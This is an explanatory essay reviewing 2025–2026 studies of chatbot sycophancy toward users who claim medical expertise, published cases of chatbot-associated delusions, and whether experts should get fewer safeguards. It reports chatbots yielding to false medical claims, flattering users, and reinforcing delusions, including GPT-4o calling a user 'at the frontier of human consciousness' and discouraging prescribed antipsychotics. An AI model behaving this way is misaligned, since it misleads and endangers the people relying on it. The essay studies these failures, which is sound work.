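Experts who miss an error at first might notice it when they see the results of their decisions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this by having 105 physicians treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

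They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, 118 physicians tested an ineffective drug, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they took it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 47 for the rest.

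The physicians' own choices made the false labels harder to detect. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients untreated, so they had few people to compare the treated patients with. Because the supposedly sensitive patients received the drug more often, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the supposedly less sensitive ones. A physician who compared only the two groups' recovery rates, instead of comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, would have concluded that the labels were right.

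Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, which suggests that medical training gave little protection. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, and only the physicians were told that the labels came from AI. The disease was also invented, so the physicians could not check the labels from prior knowledge. They were not warned that the system might be unreliable, and Vinas and colleagues note that most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

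The result is therefore better evidence about how doctors learn from experience than about how well they use medical knowledge. It applies to the doctor with the suspected thyroid problem if she skips the blood test and prescribes herself thyroid hormone. Tiredness often comes and goes, so she may well feel better within a few weeks. She could not know how she would have felt without the tablets, and her recovery would seem to prove that she and the chatbot were right.

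## Do AI models agree more readily with users who claim expertise?

A chatbot's answer can change with what a user says about herself, unlike the fixed advice in most of those experiments. If the chatbot agrees more readily with a doctor than with a layperson who makes the same mistake, the doctor has to catch more errors on her own.

Researchers test whether claimed expertise makes a model more likely to agree by sending it the same false claim many times and changing how the supposed user describes herself. No real users take part, so these tests measure how models respond to a claim of expertise, but not how the exchange would affect an expert's beliefs.

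### False claims from doctors and laypeople

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to false medical claims from users presented as physicians, nurses, medical students or laypeople. They took 500 medical questions with answers from US government health websites, generated a plausible false claim for each, and had a physician check the claims. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some claims arrived with the question, and others challenged an answer the model had already given. The team also varied whether the user cited invented sources and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

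When users challenged a correct answer, the models gave in to 9.01% of challenges from physicians, 8.15% from medical students, 5.77% from nurses and 5.05% from laypeople. When the false claim came with the original question, the rates were 2.91% for physicians and 2.01% for laypeople. These rates were lower partly because a model counted as giving in only if it adopted the false claim, whereas after a challenge it counted if it substantially backed away from its correct answer.

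Ping and colleagues also report that the odds of a challenge succeeding were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, although the raw success rates, 9.01% and 5.05%, differ by a factor of only 1.78. Part of the difference arises because odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. The raw rates correspond to odds of 0.099 and 0.053, a ratio of 1.86. The rest arises mainly because the 2.62 figure compares physicians with laypeople on the same question and model, and some questions produced far more false agreement than others.

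Suppose a model gives in to laypeople 1% of the time on one question and 50% of the time on another, and claiming to be a physician multiplies the odds of giving in by 2.62 on both. The rates rise to 2.6% and 72%, and their average rises from 25.5% to 37.5%. The odds calculated from these averages rise by a factor of only 1.75, because averaging across questions shrinks the ratio. The raw rates therefore better indicate how many errors users would end up with, while the odds ratio better describes how much the claimed role matters on a given question.

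### How much more accurate doctors would need to be

Doctors probably make fewer false claims about medicine than laypeople do, which could offset AI models' greater readiness to agree with them. At the raw rates of 9.01% for doctors and 5.05% for laypeople, doctors would have fewer errors endorsed only if they pressed false claims less than about 56% as often as laypeople did.

This break-even point varies widely between the models that Ping and colleagues tested.

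| Model | Gave in to laypeople | Gave in to physicians | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.50% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 5.08% | 17% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 8.53% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 10.56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 20.81% | 47% |
| All five | 5.05% | 9.01% | 56% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the user's claimed role hardly matters in practice, because the model gave in to fewer than 1% of challenges from any group. The same model graded all the responses, including its own, but its grades on a sample closely matched those of human raters. Qwen3 would agree with fewer false claims from physicians than from laypeople only if physicians pressed such claims less than about a sixth as often.

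Many doctors could probably meet the 56% standard on everyday medical questions. However, the calculation assumes that their false claims are no harder to reject than a layperson's, since the experiment used the same claims for everyone. A real doctor's mistakes are likely to be more plausible. The calculation also covers total errors rather than the risk for any one belief. The doctor with the thyroid complaint already leans towards a belief that may be false, and being right about most other things doesn't make the chatbot more likely to reject it.

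Some of the gap between physicians and laypeople could be due to confident wording, because the scripts differed in more than the user's role. Physicians began their claims with "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", while laypeople began with "I read online that", which sounds less sure and names a poor source. Medical students, who cited their coursework, got more agreement than nurses, who cited clinical experience, so agreement didn't simply rise with professional rank.

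### Experiments in which claimed expertise hardly mattered

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found that a user's claim of expertise had almost no effect on models' accuracy. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,600 short-answer factual questions and added a right or wrong opinion from the user in 21 different wordings. Accuracy varied by at most two percentage points between versions in which the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in something else or no expert at all.

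Models responded more to how sure the user sounded than to claims of expertise, although confidence had less influence when the user's opinion was wrong. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than when the user gave no opinion. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have changed the task. A model that is told what "we" think and then asked what "we" think might reasonably repeat it.

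The wording with the next largest effect attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert in the area and lowered accuracy by 16 points. These models were therefore swayed more easily by someone else's reported expertise than by the user's own.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, reached a similar conclusion by testing seven small models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert such as a professor changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. Wang and colleagues also found that two of the models internally represented the three kinds of user in largely the same way, so claimed expertise could have little effect on their answers. But the seven models included older ones such as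 OPT and Pythia, which had never been trained as chat assistants, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots.

### Experiments in which it mattered a great deal

Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, avoided the main weakness of Ping's scripts by keeping the wording of the opinion the same. They gave models medical exam questions and added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option. In another version, "I am a Medical Expert" came first. In a third, they told the model in the system prompt, the standing instructions from a developer, that it was an assistant to a medical expert.

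The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, after a small deduction for random switching.

| Model tested by Christophe and colleagues | Opinion alone | User claims to be an expert | Role in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4% | 27% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 3% | 15% | not reported |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 31% | 13% |
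| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 5% | 2% |

Every model became more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the user claimed expertise in the conversation, in some cases several times more likely. The paper gives conflicting rates for GPT-5.2, with 5% or less in the main text and 17% in the detailed results. The 17% is more credible because the detailed results also show the model's accuracy falling by 11 points.

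Most of the effect disappeared when the user's role was stated in the system prompt instead of the chat. A doctor who introduces herself in the chat may therefore get more agreement than one using a hospital tool that already identifies its users as doctors. Christophe and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign of fragility, because moving one sentence shouldn't change a model's medical judgement.

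Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that incorrect hints influenced three small models more when they were attributed to someone of higher medical rank. Each hint said that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer to an exam question was correct. The physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% without a hint to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

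The team then estimated which answer a model would have given if it had stopped partway through its processing. In Gemma, a model from Google, the correct answer ranked above the physician's until a late stage, when the order abruptly reversed. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably prevent the switch. In one example about a patient with diabetes, Gemma correctly worked out that bicarbonate should be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. An expert who read the reasoning closely could catch such a contradiction, but she would have little reason to check an answer that agreed with her.

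### Why the results conflict

Seo and colleagues suggest that claimed expertise matters more on questions that are open to dispute, such as who is the father of physics, than on questions with a single verifiable answer. Deferring to an expert makes more sense when the answer is a matter of judgement. But Christophe's and Joswin's teams found large effects on questions with one correct answer. The explanation may still be partly right, because diagnosing a patient in an exam question requires more judgement than recalling a fact.

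Pushback after an answer can't be the whole explanation either, because Christophe and colleagues found a large effect without it. Pushback does seem to strengthen the effect, though. In Ping's experiment, physicians' odds of success were 1.83 times those of laypeople when the false claim came with the question, and 2.62 times when it challenged an answer.

The choice of model matters, since results differed between models within Ping's experiment. Yet Wang's, Seo's and Joswin's teams all tested the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only Joswin and colleagues found a large effect of expertise. Prompt order could explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues put the user's opinion before the question, whereas Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim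 from before the question to after it made five models up to 9.9 points more likely to agree. However, Seo and colleagues also put the opinion after the question, so order doesn't explain their result.

The kind of credential may matter more. Joswin and colleagues attributed the hint to a person with a specific medical title, while Seo and colleagues had users describe themselves as experts in "this area". When Christophe and colleagues tested a Llama model of the same size on the same medical exam, a user's claim to be a medical expert raised its rate of false agreement only from 21% to 22%. A specific title held by somebody else may increase this model's false agreement more than a user's general claim of expertise. No experiment has varied the title, the speaker and the type of question together, so this is only a plausible explanation.

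The medical experiments are the most relevant to the doctor, because she would be claiming medical expertise while asking a medical question. They give her good reason to expect less resistance from some models, but the difference varies too much with the model and the wording to predict its size.

### The model's own uncertainty

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models yield because they are unsure of the answer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, answered each multiple-choice question about medicine, economics or business 50 or 100 times. The paper measured uncertainty as the entropy of a model's answers to a question, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of attempts that chose a given option. Entropy is zero if the model always chooses the same option, one bit if its choices are split evenly between two options, and two bits if they are split evenly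 among four.

The researchers then asked each question again with four options, and suggested a fifth, wrong option after the model had chosen. On economics questions, models switched to the new option 10.1% of the time when they had been certain and 37.6% when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29.0% and 39.6%. Models also tended to switch more often when the suggestion was a wrong answer they had found plausible.

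Models were generally more likely to switch when the attending physician or a panel of senior economists suggested the new option than when the researchers introduced it neutrally. In GPT-5.4, an authority's suggestion increased switching mainly when the model was already uncertain.

A doctor's title may make little difference on an easy question with an obvious answer. But if experts ask chatbots harder questions than laypeople do, they will encounter weak pushback more often than an experiment with identical questions would suggest, and the true break-even point will be lower than 56%.

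### Tests on more recent commercial models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, and results for commercial ones are less consistent. In May 2026, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote 200 cases for which all the models initially recommended the correct treatment, then challenged the recommendation in nine roles. The models gave in 7.1% of the time overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 2.4% to 15.3%.

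Models agreed more often with users in vulnerable roles than with those in positions of authority, the reverse of what the researchers expected. But the role with the highest agreement rate, 19.3%, was the medical student, which they classed as vulnerable. Medical students also did well in Ping's experiment. They have more medical training than most patients, so the result doesn't show that a user's training makes a model less likely to agree, though it does count against the assumption that a more senior title always wins more agreement.

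*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, along with seven open-weight models. Simulated patients described their symptoms, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three rounds without adding new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% across all nine models.

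None of these patients claimed a professional qualification, but one type presented herself as an expert on her own illness. She said she had researched her condition for months, used medical terms and complained that doctors kept dismissing her. The models adopted her diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations on average, about twice as often as for any other type, though Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 9.3%. The doctor with the thyroid complaint could easily sound like this patient, even without mentioning her profession.

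The models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations in which a patient expressed doubt without naming another diagnosis. Newer models therefore still yield to pressure, but there is no comparable test of whether Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna yields more to a doctor than to a layperson.

### When a model should defer

A model can give an expert's opinion more weight without being sycophantic. Guo and colleagues argue that an assistant for physicians should remain open to correction, while a tool for patients should change its answers less readily. How much a model should defer depends on how likely the expert is to be right and how well supported the model's own answer is.

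Suppose a model must choose between two diagnoses, and gives a 30% chance to the one that the user proposes. If she is a specialist who is right about such choices 80% of the time, her opinion should raise that to 63%, so the model should change its answer. A layperson who is right 55% of the time should raise it only to 34%. If the model had started at 5%, even the specialist should raise it only to 17%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.)

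A typed claim to be a specialist is weaker evidence because anyone can make it. If only half the people who made it were specialists and the rest were laypeople, the opinion should raise the model's 30% to 47%, so the model should keep its original answer. Even a true claim may be misleading, because the specialist's 80% describes her usual judgements about patients and she may do worse when she assesses herself.

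Much of the agreement in Ping's experiment went further than this reasoning justifies. The model gave in to 6.3% of challenges even when its instructions contained the verified answer, which was better evidence than the user's expertise.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight models 61 published hospital cases, with or without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. The models' own lists included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it than when they saw no list, and 5.4 points less often when the clinician's list omitted it.

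On these figures, a clinician's input would make the models more accurate on average if her list were right more than about 21% of the time. But a clinician who has already thought of the correct diagnosis learns little when a model repeats it. She needs the model's help most when she has missed the diagnosis, which is also when her input makes its answer worse.

Lopez and colleagues also had clinicians argue for either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the most plausible incorrect ones, so it gave clinicians almost no independent check on their mistakes. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length accepted only about 6% to 7% of those incorrect arguments, but they also rejected most of the correct ones, accepting about 27%.

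Models would do better to ask for the evidence behind a claim of expertise, since a doctor who is right can often point to a symptom or a test result. Some models instead gave more weight to opinions given without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when a clinician merely asserted a plausible alternative, and 42.9% of the time when the clinician explained it. GPT-5 without extended reasoning showed the opposite pattern, abandoning the correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time after a bare assertion and 45.7% after an explanation. Lopez and colleagues suggest that some models may treat a bare assertion as authoritative clinical judgement.

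Admitting uncertainty helped more consistently. When the clinician began her message by saying she was not confident in her reasoning, an incorrect list no longer reduced GPT-5's accuracy, and a correct list still improved it. But a doctor who is sure that her own thyroid is underactive is unlikely to add that sentence.

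## What do recorded cases of AI-associated delusion show about trained and educated users?

No real users took part in those experiments, but psychiatrists have begun to describe real people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. A delusion is a false belief held despite clear evidence against it. Several had professional training or a university education, so their cases can test the claim that such users are safe. The cases are more relevant than most of the evidence so far because a chatbot supported a false belief in a real conversation. But most of these people became seriously ill, unlike a doctor who is well enough to work and is wrong about her thyroid.

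### A medical professional who understood language models

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She told them she had worked extensively with large language models as a student and in her job, and she had a firm understanding of how they work. However, she had never used a chatbot.

After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions and partly to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock more.

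ChatGPT corrected her on some points, saying that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it reassured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

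She had never been psychotic or manic before, but she had several risk factors besides the chatbot. She had hardly slept, was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had a history of depression and anxiety. She also described herself as long prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or mania fuelled by lack of sleep.

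After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent another three days in hospital.

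Pierre and colleagues report that the patient's second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her. They still conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped her delusions form the first time.

In López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may worsen an illness to which someone was already prone. The third seems to fit Ms. A's first episode best, but one case isn't enough to rule out the other two.

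Ms. A's understanding of language models did not prevent either episode. It was relevant, because her belief that ChatGPT could put her in touch with a dead man was partly a belief about what language models can do. Her comment about GPT-5 suggests she knew that she had been steering GPT-4o, yet she believed what it told her. Pierre and colleagues list better AI literacy among the preventive measures worth studying, because people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. Better literacy may help many users, but Ms. A already knew much of what a course would teach, and it is unknown whether she would have used that knowledge if she had slept.

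### Education, partial knowledge and experience with AI

A Danish man in his twenties had none of Ms. A's main risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs or medication, and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. But he was under strain because he was finishing his master's thesis, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, and another close relative was dying.

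He began using ChatGPT heavily for the thesis, then uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to an ancient resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He contacted several politicians, and his family eventually took him to hospital, where doctors found that he was manic.

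He went home after five days. He later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left but had known what to say to get out, so his abilities may have helped him hide the illness. He recovered, graduated and found a full-time job. The psychiatrists who described his case share his view that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT. They may be right, but a stressed man of his age can have a first manic episode without a chatbot. They don't say what he was studying, and unless it was finance, his case is evidence about education rather than domain expertise.

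*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes another patient, a 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he was surprised to find advice only about eating less sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and was hallucinating within a day. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal maximum. He recovered during three weeks of treatment.

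The bromide caused these delusions, not persuasion by ChatGPT. The relevant false belief is the man's earlier one that bromide could safely replace chloride in his diet. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he said ChatGPT had strengthened his belief in the experiment, but his doctors never saw the conversation. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors think probably referred to uses such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but gave no specific health warning.

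This man's doctors mention a "history of studying nutrition in college" but no degree or job in the field, so it would be an exaggeration to call him an expert. They say this history inspired his experiment. It may have given him the confidence to try an unusual diet but not enough knowledge to see the danger. A qualified dietitian might well have rejected the idea at once.

Practical experience can also make people too trusting. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had used AI at home and at work for several years and found it reliable. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and became convinced that his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked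 what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. Even so, the man's account helps explain how experience with AI could fail to protect a user. Frequent chatbot users seemed better at discounting flattery in some of the experiments described earlier, but this man had learned to trust AI on tasks where it worked, and he extended that trust to questions about his own mind.

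Recorded cases also include patients without professional training. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already in treatment for a first psychotic episode. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 41-year-old man who became psychotic after using AI heavily for work, but he had been psychotic before, was taking hormones and had hardly slept. The people in the recorded cases have very different levels of knowledge, and there are too few cases to reveal a pattern.

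### One hospital's records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched its records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The search, reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept those about patients with a psychotic disorder, and read them to see what role AI had played.

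The researchers found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, or about one in 7,700 of all the patients. They judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these 28 and set off new symptoms in only three. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

Seventeen of those 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who had used AI for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but psychiatrists may also ask new patients more questions about their recent lives.

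Bergson and colleagues report the patients' age, sex, race and psychiatric history, but not their occupation or education, so the 28 could include several doctors or none. The figure of one in 7,700 also doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because many of the 215,712 patients may never have used one, and psychiatrists don't always ask about chatbots or record the answer.

Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% agrees with an OpenAI estimate, but the two numbers measure different things. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate covers a single week and includes people whose illness may have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

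### Chat logs and interviews

Medical notes rarely record what a chatbot said, so other researchers have studied the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. The team defined 28 labels, such as one for a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a Gemini model to identify which applied to each message.

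By this measure, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that such ideas become "multibillion-dollar IP". Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, including ideas for travelling faster than light. One of the nine became convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. A researcher with an untested theory would welcome the same praise.

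The 37.5% is only a rough estimate. When Moore's team checked 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each label, Gemini had applied the label 49 times, and most human raters agreed with only 19 of those. The raters also found six cases that Gemini had missed, so Gemini applied the labels about twice as often as people did. Its accuracy may have been better or worse for grand significance. One person also supplied 31% of all the messages, so any overall percentage depends heavily on a few users. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether their chatbots praised them just as much.

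When Moore and colleagues could identify the model, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 users and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals.

Moore and colleagues don't report the volunteers' occupation or education. They asked a few optional questions, such as age and gender, and most volunteers left them blank. The subject of a delusion is a poor guide to a person's training, because someone with no training in physics can spend months discussing it with a chatbot.

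Interviews have the same gap. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to technical projects or sweeping theories. Some came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and some publicised their work or tried to patent it. The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists astrophysics, cryptography, coding and mathematics among the topics. Neither source reports whether any of the nine was an expert in the topic they discussed with the chatbot.

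### How cases come to light

The largest collection of reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. Chandra and colleagues put its total at almost 300 cases by early 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 responses to the group's online survey, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the responses.

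Most responses did not mention whether the user was employed. Where they did, 47 users were employed and six were unemployed. The form for relatives included a question about whether the person had lost a job, but none about what the job was. Morrin and colleagues found that 60% of relatives' reports described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of users' reports. People who still believe their delusions have no reason to report them, so a survey like this will miss many such people unless their families reply.

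Moore's team received some of its chat logs from the same support group and others from people journalists had already written about. Yang's team interviewed many of the people in Moore's study. These projects therefore don't provide independent evidence, and adding up their participants would count some people more than once.

The Danish student's case shows that identifying a case can depend on press coverage. His hospital paid little attention to his use of ChatGPT while he was a patient. Six months later he read a newspaper article about AI and delusions, which said the newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, who then interviewed his psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist read the full conversation only then. If the student had not seen the article, the hospital would probably have recorded an ordinary case of mania.

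This selection could make educated people look more vulnerable than they are. They may be more likely to connect their illness with a chatbot, keep the logs and write to a reporter. Journalists and medical journal editors also have reason to prefer surprising cases, and a professional who understands language models is a more surprising case than someone with a long history of psychosis.

Selection could also hide experts, since a doctor who recovered from a delusional spiral might tell nobody for fear of losing her licence. We don't know which effect is larger. Press reports are also a poor basis for diagnosis. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, warns that the media cases lack formal diagnostic rigour and that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused the delusions.

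### The missing denominator

If Ms. A described her experience accurately, her case disproves the claim that professional training and a good understanding of language models make a user immune. But companies more often need to know whether experts face less risk than other users. To find out, they would have to know how many experts use chatbots without coming to harm.

Suppose researchers collected 100 cases and found that ten of the patients were doctors. The table shows what this would mean for different numbers of doctors among chatbot users. The last column assumes that a doctor's case is only half as likely as anyone else's to come to light. (All the numbers are invented.)

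| Doctors' share of all users | Doctors' risk compared with other users' | Risk if half of doctors' cases stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 times as high | 4.2 times as high |
| 10% | the same | twice as high |
| 20% | 0.44 times as high | 0.89 times as high |

The same count of ten doctors could mean that expertise more than halves the risk or that it quadruples it. Published cases don't provide even that count, because the larger studies did not report occupations.

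Even if one hospital recorded occupations, finding no doctors among its cases would reveal very little about doctors' risk. Suppose 1% of Vanderbilt's patients were doctors. The chance of finding none among the 28 cases would be 75% if doctors faced the same risk as everyone else, and still 43% if their risk were three times as high.

A simple count of users would also be misleading, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week has much less exposure than someone who talks to a chatbot all night. Researchers would have to compare experts with other people who use chatbots about as much and for similar purposes, and allow for working conditions. Ms. A was on call before her first episode, and lack of sleep can contribute to mania. If doctors had more delusions than other users, their night shifts might be the reason, and their knowledge might still be protecting them a little.

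López González reports that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records. This could help show whether heavy chatbot use tends to come before or after symptoms. But a study of psychiatric patients would miss most experts who hold false beliefs without being delusional, such as a doctor who misdiagnoses her own thyroid condition or a scientist who spends years on a bad theory, even if a chatbot had encouraged those beliefs.

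## Should expert users get fewer safeguards?

Doctors already use chatbots, so companies must decide how a chatbot should treat them before studies like these are available. The decision is easier if we separate two kinds of safeguard. An access restriction limits the information or help an AI system gives a user, such as when it refuses to state the highest safe dose of a sedative. A corrective safeguard is a behaviour or design feature that challenges, checks or declines to endorse a user's false belief. A clinician may need frank dosing information and still need correction when she misreads a scan.

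Companies restrict access to information mainly because a user might misunderstand or misuse it. A medical licence is good evidence that a user will understand dosing information, and some evidence that she has a proper reason to ask for it. Companies also build in safeguards that correct users, because a user may be wrong about the question she is discussing. A licence makes that less likely, but a doctor who misreads a scan still needs correction.

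Lifting an access restriction also gives the doctor information she didn't have, whereas removing a corrective safeguard deprives her of objections the chatbot could have raised.

### How one argument turns into the other

The argument for giving doctors frank answers rests on their ability to judge what they read. The chatbot still needs to assess what a doctor tells it, because a doctor can judge an answer well and still miss a mistake in her own opinion when the answer agrees with it. In Rikard Rosenbacke's experiment, physicians almost never changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it.

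An instruction to leave out warnings for experts can also remove information they need. Suppose a hospital tells its chatbot that the user is a physician and that it should leave out warnings. The hospital wants to remove sentences such as "consult a doctor", which are useless to its staff. But the chatbot might also leave out that tiredness and weight gain fit several conditions besides the one the physician suspects, because that can look like a warning too. Experiments have found that some models agree more readily with people who claim expertise, but they haven't established whether an instruction like this one increases that tendency.

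### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition gave each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels from highest to lowest are root (which nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline. The table shows the levels of five relevant rules in that edition.

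| Rule in the 2025 Model Spec | Kind of safeguard | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Give no detailed steps for making weapons or for other dangerous or illicit acts | Access restriction | Root |
| Give information, but no definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Mainly access restriction | Developer |
| Do not encourage delusions or mania | Corrective safeguard | Root |
| Do not be sycophantic | Corrective safeguard | User |
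| Point out when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Corrective safeguard | Guideline |

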